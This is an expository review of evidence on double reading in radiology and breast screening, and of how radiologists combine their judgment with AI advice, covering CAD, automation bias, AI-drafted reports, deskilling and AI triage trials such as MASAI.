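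A later review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) is less favorable to double reading on recalls. It compared single reading with double reading followed by consensus or arbitration. In three studies covering 252,240 women, sensitivity was 75% for single reading and 83% for double reading, and specificity was 95% and 96%, respectively. A partly different group of four studies pointed to 8% more recalls with double reading, but the confidence interval included a slight decrease. The review found no difference in accuracy between consensus and arbitration.

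The conflict over recalls is smaller than it looks, because the share of disputes that arbiters dismiss varies from place to place. When they dismiss more than half, recalls fall below the average reader's rate. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports that arbiters in Coventry sent only 27% of 5,635 disputed cases for assessment. In *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024), consensus meetings at a unit in Northern Ireland recalled 312 of 815 women (38%). But in a Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, consensus reading would have raised referrals from 1.24% to 1.36% and sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. The Dutch radiologists already referred so few women that there were probably fewer weak suspicions for a discussion to remove.

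The benefit of finding the additional cancers is less clear. In the English cohort, cancers that only the second reader flagged were smaller than the others (14.2 millimeters on average for invasive cancers, compared with 16.7) and more often confined to the milk ducts. Some might never have harmed the woman. The best evidence that double reading finds cancers that matter comes from the Commission's review, in which interval cancers fell from 220 to 172 per 100,000 mammograms. Those figures rest on three observational studies, and the review found no estimates of the effect on deaths.

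### Keeping the second reader independent

A second reader who can see the first reader's decision may simply adopt it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using the records of 1,119,191 English women. For women at their first screening, when the first reader chose recall, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not choose recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of the women either way. Seeing the first decision therefore seems to have made second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but not more likely to agree with a dismissal.

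An agreement of this kind is harmful because at most centers it sends the woman to recall without arbitration. Centers recalled 3.96% of women after blind reading and 4.16% when the second reader could see the first reader's answer, and detected cancer at about the same rate with either method. Some of the difference in recall probably has other causes, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, even though first readers never had an earlier answer to see. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference at six centers that used both methods.

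The influence also depends on who the first reader is. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish examinations in which second readers could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. The study found no sign that this affected cancer detection, but it included only 11 readers and could easily have missed a small effect.

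Another way to make two readers more independent is to keep them from tiring at the same time. English readers usually read the same batch of mammograms in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades on the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested reversing the order for one reader in a randomized trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 centers. Software randomly chose half of the batches for one reader to start from the end, and both readers read the other half in the same order.

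Reversing the order made almost no difference:

| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

The trial was large enough to be informative. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had hoped to find five more cancers per 10,000 women, and the confidence interval, from two fewer to four more, excludes that. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned, which would dilute any effect. Most centers also let the second reader see the first reader's answer, but there was no benefit at the 16 centers with blind reading either.

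The reason seems to be that attention did not fade as the researchers expected. Between the first and the fortieth case in a batch, readers' recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, but their cancer detection rate stayed the same. This suggests that two readers miss the same cancers mainly because the cancers are hard to see, and changing the schedule doesn't make them easier to see.

### Correct opinions that lose the argument

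Arbitration sometimes overrules the reader who was right. The best data come from *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022), which followed 487,118 women in the Norwegian program. For 35,818 of them, one radiologist flagged something that the other passed. After consensus discussions, radiologists recalled 8,810 of these women and found cancer in 697, 23% of all the cancers that screening found. They dismissed the other 27,008 cases. Of those women, 97 were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening and 243 at it.

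Not all of these 340 cancers were mistakes by the consensus discussions. Some will have grown later, and because the analysis tracked each woman rather than each flagged spot, a cancer may have appeared somewhere other than the spot the radiologist flagged. If the women whose warnings were dismissed had developed cancer at the same rate as women whom both radiologists passed, there would have been about 150 cancers. The excess of about 190 is a rough estimate of how many correct warnings the discussions rejected. It could be too high, because women whose mammograms are hard to read may also have a higher risk of cancer.

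Even if all 340 cancers were already visible, consensus recalled about two-thirds of the disputed cancers but only a quarter of the disputed cases, much better than a coin toss on both counts. Recalling every case that only one reader flagged would have more than doubled the program's recalls, from 19,780 to 46,788. The additional recalls would have found at most one cancer per 79, compared with one per 6.5 for the program's actual recalls.

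Smaller studies had similar results. In *Does arbitration work?*, Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021) checked 829 disputed cases that an English unit had returned to routine screening. Eleven of the women had a cancer in the same breast at the next round. In the Dutch consensus study, double reading found 37 additional cancers, but one cancer flagged by the first reader was dismissed at consensus and later appeared as an interval cancer.

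Still, some of the dismissed women would presumably have benefited from an earlier diagnosis. In Norway, the interval cancers that followed a dismissal had a median diameter of 20 millimeters, compared with 11 millimeters for cancers found after a disputed case was recalled at consensus. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, since interval cancers tend to grow faster.

Clinics could lose fewer correct warnings by considering how strongly the lone reader suspected cancer. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues examined sending only low-suspicion disputes to a third reader and recalling women directly when suspicion was stronger. They concluded that this would reduce recalls without reducing cancer detection or sensitivity. The choice of arbiter also matters. England's *Arbitration guidance* calls for different skills from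 ordinary film reading, especially good specificity. This makes sense when most disputes are false alarms, but an arbiter who is quick to dismiss false alarms will probably also dismiss more real cancers.

An overruled opinion is also useful. After adjustment for age and screening history, the Norwegian women dismissed at consensus had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer of women whom both radiologists passed. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest personalized follow-up, which requires the program to record the dissent as well as the final decision.

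### Costs, and weaker evidence outside screening

A screening mammogram takes about 33 to 48 seconds to read, according to the European Commission's review. The review also estimates that double reading finds 37 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms but produces 443 more false positives. On those figures, finding each additional cancer takes about 25 to 36 more hours of reading, excluding arbitration, and produces about 12 more false positives.

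A Spanish thesis, *Cribado poblacional del cáncer de mama*, put the cost of double reading at €16,684 per additional cancer detected, about twice the average cost per cancer detected with a single reader. But the study covered only 28,636 mammograms, and the difference in detection (148 cancers against 137) could easily be due to chance, so the true cost could be very different.

Double reading takes more time outside screening, and its benefit is harder to establish. Geijer and Geijer excluded studies that dealt only with mammography or screening and found 46 that were too varied to pool. Rates of significant discrepancy ranged from 0.4% to 22%. One study estimated that double reading a third of all examinations took up 20–25% of working hours at the hospitals concerned.

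Many of the discrepancies had little effect on patients. In one study of 512 CT scans of injured patients, a second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but this changed the care of only 2.3% of patients. In another study, of abdominal CT in cancer patients, the figures were 17% and 3%. Specialists who reread general radiologists' reports changed them often, but in those studies the specialist's reading was usually also the reference standard, so every change counted as a correction.

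In one study of chest films, researchers combined the independent readings of eight radiologists and found that pseudo-arbitration, which uses a third reading to settle disagreements, reduced errors by 37% and added 19% to the cost of each error-free interpretation. Geijer and Geijer nevertheless recommend double reading only for selected, high-risk examinations, and think that sending images directly to specialists may be a better use of money. This evidence is closer to the problem of checking a VLM's reports, because a report contains many findings of unequal importance rather than one decision about recall.

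### Why Europe reads twice and the United States mostly doesn't

Clinics were slow to adopt double reading. In 1950 the biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy showed that it reduced errors and argued that it would pay for itself, because missed tuberculosis was so expensive. Five years later two British radiologists complained in *The Lancet* that their country was still neglecting it. Lysen attributes the slow adoption partly to the extra work and partly to professional status. Clinics could have trained cheaper readers who weren't doctors, but radiologists regarded interpretation as their own job.

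England's breast screening program eventually trained radiographers, who normally take the images, to read them as well, which the radiologists of the 1950s had resisted. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) credits this training with giving the program enough capacity for two readers per mammogram. In the trial of reading order, 143 of the 360 readers were radiographers.

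European countries adopted double reading without strong evidence for it. By the time Dinnes, Moss and colleagues (2001) reviewed the subject in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening*, about half of the countries with mammography screening were already using it, despite a lack of direct evidence from national programs. Once double reading was routine, there were fewer chances to compare it with single reading. The Commission's panel found only one suitable study of digital mammography, so it made its recommendation conditional. Its members also disagreed about the size of the benefit, with ten voting for "small", nine for "moderate" and one abstaining.

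Organized programs like England's can require every center to do a second reading, and Britain made it mandatory after the switch to digital mammography. American federal rules don't require it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain that professional societies and individual centers decide instead, and that double reading is rare.

The screening schedules may also help explain the difference. British women have a mammogram every three years, so a missed cancer can grow for years before the next one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite American figures for annual screening, in which 9.3% of women have a false-positive recall each round, compared with 3.3% in Britain. A second reader is less urgent in America because radiologists already recall far more women, and a woman whose cancer they miss may have another mammogram a year later. But arbitration might be especially useful there because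 there are so many false positives to remove. Solveig Hofvind, the head of Norway's program, and the American radiologist Christoph Lee similarly argue in AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* that more readers would probably spare American women some of the harm from false positives.

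## What happens when a radiologist reads with AI advice

A radiologist who sees a program's answer before deciding is much like a second reader who can see the first reader's decision. The radiologist's judgment is no longer independent of the program's answer, so the result depends on how well the radiologist uses the advice. American mammographers have had such advice since the late 1990s, and for years it seems to have helped them little.

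### Marks on mammograms

In computer-aided detection (CAD), software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any need follow-up. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how CAD spread in the United States. The FDA approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists still used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and CAD came to cost more than $400 million a year.

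Early results from test sets looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. They could have done nearly as well without CAD by lowering their threshold for recall. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the same increase in recalls would have raised the share of cancers identified to about 41.5%. The program marked an average of 2.8 spots per case, and at least one in 73 of the 89 cases without cancer, so a mark was very weak evidence of cancer.

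A team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of everyday practice in 2007, covering 43 facilities and 429,345 mammograms. At the seven facilities that adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, but radiologists found cancer at almost the same rate (4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after). Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that could easily be chance, and it is also about what a lower threshold alone would have produced. By contrast, a 2008 study by Gromet's group, described in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reported higher sensitivity for a single reader with only a small rise in recalls.

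Lehman and colleagues had more data and used digital mammograms rather than film. They compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 read without it.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Among the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They often had CAD at one site and not at another, so differences between sites may explain some of this, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the subgroup. But they also cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to flag visible masses that CAD had failed to mark, possibly because they wrongly took the missing mark as reassurance.

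Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. That estimate shouldn't be applied to today's systems, which learn from very large collections of labeled images and usually attach a level of suspicion to what they mark. In the Swedish MASAI trial, discussed in the next section, radiologists found more cancers with AI support than with standard double reading. CAD failed because it made too many false marks and because of how people respond to advice. Better software removes the first problem, and newer experiments have tested the second with much better software.

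### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these experiments, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest films from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a research model from 2019 that gives a probability for each of 14 findings from the film alone. Radiologists ordinarily also have the reason for the examination and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, which the researchers call contextual information.

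Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the film alone, the film with the AI's probabilities, the film with the clinical history, and the film with both. For each finding, they moved a slider to rate how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers ran three versions of the experiment because each had a weakness that the others could make up for.

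- In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 films each, 15 per condition, and never saw a film twice.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 films under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 films without the AI and then again with it, so they couldn't have remembered the AI's answer the first time.

Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York set the reference standard. A finding counted as present if the average probability they assigned it was above 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement with these five experts, not with a CT scan. The results still held when the researchers set the standard in other ways, such as keeping only the clear cases.

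The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The area under the ROC curve was 0.85 for the AI, higher than for 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their answers moved 18.3% closer to the AI's. But on average they got no closer to the experts' answers, and they took about 4% longer.

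Clinical history brought radiologists 4.0% closer to the experts' verdicts. The experts had read the history too, so some of this improvement may reflect the same notes swaying both groups in the same direction. Still, it suggests that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks.

The average effect of the AI was near zero because gains and losses canceled. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a probability near zero, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there. That comparison is less convincing, because people whose first answer is extreme tend to give a less extreme one on any second reading.

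### The Bayesian benchmark

More information should never make an ideal reasoner worse on average. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule. If $H$ is what the radiologist has seen and $A$ is the AI's output, then

$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid A, H)}{P(\text{absent} \mid A, H)} = \frac{P(A \mid \text{present}, H)}{P(A \mid \text{absent}, H)} \times \frac{P(\text{present} \mid H)}{P(\text{absent} \mid H)}$$

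The last fraction is the radiologist's own odds before seeing the AI's output. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the AI gives this output when the finding is present than when it is absent. The $H$ in that fraction means the ratio has to come from films that look like this one to the radiologist, because the AI works from the same film and the same shadow can mislead both of them.

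The researchers then fitted a version with two weights:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{likelihood ratio}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

An ideal reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and uses the right likelihood ratio. The version that best fitted the radiologists had $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so they gave the AI far less weight than their own reading. The researchers call this mistake automation neglect. The best-fitting version also used the likelihood ratio for all films instead of the one for similar films, which treats the AI's errors as unrelated to the radiologists' own. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect.

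An invented example shows how the mistakes interact. Out of 1,000 films, 100 show an opacity. A radiologist gives 80 of the 1,000 films a 50% chance of showing one, and 40 of those 80 do, so the radiologist's estimate is right. The AI gives each film a low, middling or high score.

| AI's score | All films: with / without opacity | The 80 undecided films: with / without | Correct probability | If the radiologist assumes independence | The same, with a weight of 0.26 |
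|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 / 780 | 2 / 10 | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| Middling | 30 / 90 | 10 / 20 | 33% | 75% | 57% |
| High | 60 / 30 | 28 / 10 | 74% | 95% | 68% |

Across all films, the AI gives a middling score to 30% of those with an opacity and 10% of those without, so a middling score seems to triple the odds of an opacity. Among films the radiologist is undecided about, however, the AI gives a middling score to 25% of those with an opacity and 50% of those without. It usually gives a high score when one of these films has an opacity, so a middling score should halve the odds. The radiologist should therefore lower the estimated probability of an opacity from 50% to 33%, but raises it instead.

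When the AI gives a low score, the radiologist adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, which fits the finding that the AI helped when it rated an abnormality as almost certainly absent. In the row with the middling score, giving the AI too little weight limits the damage. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them how its errors overlap with theirs, would move them from 57% toward 75%.

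The researchers estimate that the real radiologists should have moved in the opposite direction in 22.5% of readings, where the AI advice left their probabilities 4.2 percentage points farther from the experts' verdict. In another 52.4%, radiologists moved in the right direction but risked going too far, and they ended up 3.2 points farther away. In the remaining 25.1%, they ended up 9.5 points closer. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel out.

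These estimates assume that the probabilities a radiologist reported capture everything relevant that the radiologist saw, which can't be quite true. The researchers also did not preregister the model behind the estimates. The lack of an average benefit doesn't depend on that model, because it comes directly from the experiment.

### The AI or the radiologist, but rarely both

Agarwal and colleagues next asked who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. Their rule assigns each case using only the AI's score. They priced a reading at $10, roughly what they paid. They inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding, and tried a range of dollar values for a miss.

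When the AI was nearly sure that a finding was absent, seeing its score improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone did even better and cost nothing. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than it did, and they did best without seeing its score. An assisted radiologist is therefore rarely the best choice. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take up to 51% of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's score.

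This follows from how radiologists used the AI. An ideal reasoner would always want to see the AI's score, so every case sent to a human would come with it. The conclusion would change if someone found a way to correct the two mistakes.

The conclusion is well supported for a tool that gives probabilities, but it is hard to apply to a whole report, because the AI's confidence may be high for the lungs and low for the heart on the same film. A radiologist who notices that the AI's score is missing could also infer that the case is difficult. Agarwal and colleagues treat one finding at a time and leave open whether their results extend to generative AI.

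A trial with written cases suggests that physicians may gain little from AI advice even when the AI outperforms them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little from it.

### When the advice is wrong

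Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion despite evidence one would otherwise have used. The best-known demonstration in radiology is by Dratsch and colleagues. As Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with categories suggested by what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

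| Experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These startling numbers don't estimate what happens in a clinic. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI, no patient depended on the answers, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. If the right advice helped at all, part of each drop comes from losing that help, and the harm from the wrong advice alone is smaller than the full drop.

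In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. False alarms from the AI cut the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Each group had only 30 such readings, so it may be luck that the very experienced readers showed no effect at all.

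The AI's misses may be more dangerous than its false alarms, because they give the reader nothing to check. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, whose median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and used deliberately difficult cases, but its result matches what Lehman and colleagues suspected about unmarked cancers. Radiologists could also be more likely to miss an abnormality if a VLM's draft leaves it out.

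People also follow wrong advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### Too little weight and too much trust

Agarwal's and Dratsch's results are easier to reconcile than they look, even though Agarwal's radiologists seem to have trusted the AI too little and Dratsch's too much. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, names both algorithmic aversion (too little trust) and automation bias (too much).

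Agarwal and colleagues measured the response to all of the AI's output, most of it useful. Dratsch and colleagues reported results for cases where the advice was wrong, and where any trust in it does harm. A reader who always follows advice that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time, but wrong whenever the advice is wrong. A big drop in accuracy on those cases therefore doesn't prove that a reader relies on the advice too much.

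The inexperienced readers in Dratsch's study responded in nearly the same way whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, so they rejected too much good advice and accepted too much bad advice in the same sitting. They agreed with right suggestions about 80% of the time, and when the suggestion was wrong they were wrong about 80% of the time, presumably in most cases because they had accepted it. At those rates they would get about 62% of the 40 mammograms right, while copying every suggestion would have scored 70%.

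The response scales also differ. Agarwal's radiologists answered on a slider, where a small influence from the AI produces a small change in the answer. Dratsch's had to choose one category, and a small influence can change the choice of someone hesitating between two. The kind of advice probably matters too, since a suggested category is already an answer, whereas a probability still needs interpreting. Seeing ten correct suggestions in a row can also easily lead radiologists to trust a system more than they should.

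The common problem seems to be that radiologists can't easily tell when to follow the AI's advice. An overseer who tries to raise or lower their trust in general will reduce one kind of error, either ignoring good advice or following bad advice, and increase the other.

Agreement rates from hospitals can't show whether radiologists more often accept an AI's mistakes or overrule its correct results. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that radiologists at Northwell Health who had seen an AI's result for clots in the lungs agreed with it in 98% of more than 30,000 patients. In the remaining 2%, the AI was right 23% of the time. The radiologists were usually right to overrule it, but the disagreements can't show how often they accepted its mistakes.

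### Drafted reports

A drafted report goes further than a mark or a probability, because it supplies the words the radiologist would otherwise write. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) tested a milder form, in which a vision-language model suggested the next few words in gray as the radiologist typed. The radiologist could accept them with the Tab key or keep typing. Three radiologists, two of them still in training, each reported 50 chest films with the tool and without it.

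Average writing time fell 7.8%, from 114 to 105 seconds, which could be chance (p = 0.08). The radiologist who accepted the largest share of suggestions, 68%, was 27% faster. Another, who accepted 41%, was 9% slower, which could also be chance, but still rated the tool four out of five for improving writing speed. Hospitals therefore shouldn't rely on users' impressions of time saved.

Pellegrini and colleagues also report an 18% time saving on complex reports, but they defined complexity by how long the same report had taken without AI. A report that took unusually long once tends to take less time on another occasion even without AI, so the 18% figure is probably too high. The 13% slowdown on simpler reports is suspect for the same reason.

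Software compared the reports with the hospital's originals, but nobody reread the films to count errors. Agreement on findings scored 0.37 with AI and 0.40 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. With AI, the wording was slightly closer to the originals, as expected if a model trained on the same hospital's reports supplies some of the words. The study is much too small to show that suggested text is safe.

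Aidoc, which sells AI to hospitals, has published much more favorable results for First Read, its investigational software for drafting whole reports. The company announced these preliminary figures, which are its own, on November 30, 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT scans and chest films without knowing which reports had involved First Read, and scored the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER.

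| Aidoc's preliminary results | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies on CT | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Discrepancies on chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% |

If the tool caused these differences, it prevented about one discrepancy per 50 CT scans and one per 67 chest films, a large benefit. Blind review is a strength, but it can't correct for differences between the two groups of cases. Unless the company assigned First Read at random, better radiologists or easier scans could account for some of the gap. Reviewers also miss findings, as everyday audits show, and probably miss more of those that a fluent report leaves out. A randomized trial with CT or follow-up as the reference standard would be far more convincing.

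### Reading first, showing uncertainty and training

If advice sways readers, they could commit to an answer before seeing the advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) read mammograms of 223 breasts. Four weeks later they saw the images again, with their own first answers and the AI's output. They changed their BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of readings. They flagged 82.3% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%, without flagging noticeably more of the others.

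The radiologists seem to have used the advice carefully, but no group reread the images without AI, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Reading the images first also doesn't eliminate the mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues found. They estimated those mistakes partly from the version of their experiment in which every radiologist had read the film before seeing the AI's advice.

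The more certain benefit of reading first is a record of what the radiologist thought independently. A hospital can compare that record with the AI's answer and look again only where they differ. In *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023), software did this for more than 111,000 CT scans. It called for a review when the AI had found something that the radiologist's report didn't mention and the radiologist had never opened the AI's result. That happened 46 times, and the AI was right in 26. This safeguard adds very little work, but it can't catch anything that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

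Another proposal is to show radiologists when the AI is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a conference result for a system that sorts mammograms into three zones. In two zones the AI's positive or negative prediction is reliable, and in the third the system advises radiologists to rely on their own judgment. Average sensitivity was 95% with this system (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly.

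The idea is good because the uncertain zone is where Agarwal's radiologists did worse with AI, but the result needs confirmation. About a third of the women whom unaided radiologists cleared in this test had cancer, so the test set was very different from ordinary screening. A large rise in sensitivity without a clear change in the area under the curve could also mean that the radiologists mostly lowered their thresholds.

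If the uncertain zone works, it may be because it comes with instructions for what to do. The radiologists in Agarwal's study could already see that a probability of 40% was uncertain, but it still misled them. A general warning doesn't seem to be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest films followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. When the AI is uncertain, hiding its answer might be safer than labeling it as uncertain.

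The evidence for training is weaker than one might hope. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who then received wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six written cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received no wrong suggestions. The course didn't remove the harm, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced it. Agarwal's radiologists had also studied 50 examples of the AI's output and passed a comprehension test.

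Clinical experience seems to protect more against wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents written descriptions of breast images, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Junior residents chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong and 77.3% when it was right. For advanced residents, the figures were 89.3% and 90.7%. But these residents read the findings in words, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so a knowledgeable reader could spot the contradiction. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists had to judge the images themselves, and wrong suggestions misled many of them.

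Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up work in which radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from AI, while neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Feedback on a radiologist's past mistakes might therefore be more useful than more training on how AI works, though nobody in these studies tested that.

### Losing the skill to read alone

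People who rely on AI every day may get worse at working without it. The direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

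The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after statistical adjustment. But patients examined without AI after it became available may have differed from the earlier patients, and other things may have changed over those months. Doctors might also have been less careful without the AI rather than less able, which would be easier to reverse.

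AI can still leave patients better off overall. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, similar software raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of skill matters most when the software is unavailable or misses something. It would matter more for someone who checks a VLM's reports, because their job is to notice what the VLM missed.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) gives a small reason to doubt that radiologists who rely on AI inevitably lose skill. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD used it for almost nine in ten of their mammograms. In the mammograms they read without it, they still found 89.6% of cancers, at least as large a share as other radiologists found. But CAD's marks were so often wrong that radiologists had to keep examining the images themselves, and they would get much less of that practice with a model that is nearly always right.

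## Dividing cases between AI and radiologists

Radiologists who see an AI's answer often use it badly, so Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist, not both. Breast screening is well suited to this approach because European programs pay for two readings of every mammogram, and nearly all are normal.

### Four arrangements

1. AI sets the number of human readers. The program gives each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist reads those with low scores and two read those with high scores, so a person still looks at every image.
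2. AI replaces the second reader. One radiologist and the program read each mammogram independently. If neither flags it, the woman gets a normal result. If either does, radiologists discuss the case and decide.
3. AI clears normal cases alone. Women whose mammograms score below a cutoff get a normal result without any human reading. Radiologists read the rest.
4. A learned rule assigns each case. Developers compare past AI scores and radiologists' decisions with the eventual diagnoses, to find the scores at which radiologists did better. New cases with those scores go to radiologists, and the AI decides the others.

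### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested the first arrangement. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The cutoffs were meant to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10.

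Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots, but these marks stayed hidden until radiologists turned them on at the end of their reading. For roughly the top 1% of scores, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Biopsies and surgical samples confirmed the cancers, and two years of follow-up revealed those that screening had missed. The last three rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

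| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less screen reading and found 29% more cancers.

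The trial mainly tested whether AI support would leave too many interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more than with double reading because AI support would save work. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Since 18% is below the 20% limit, the result counts as non-inferior.

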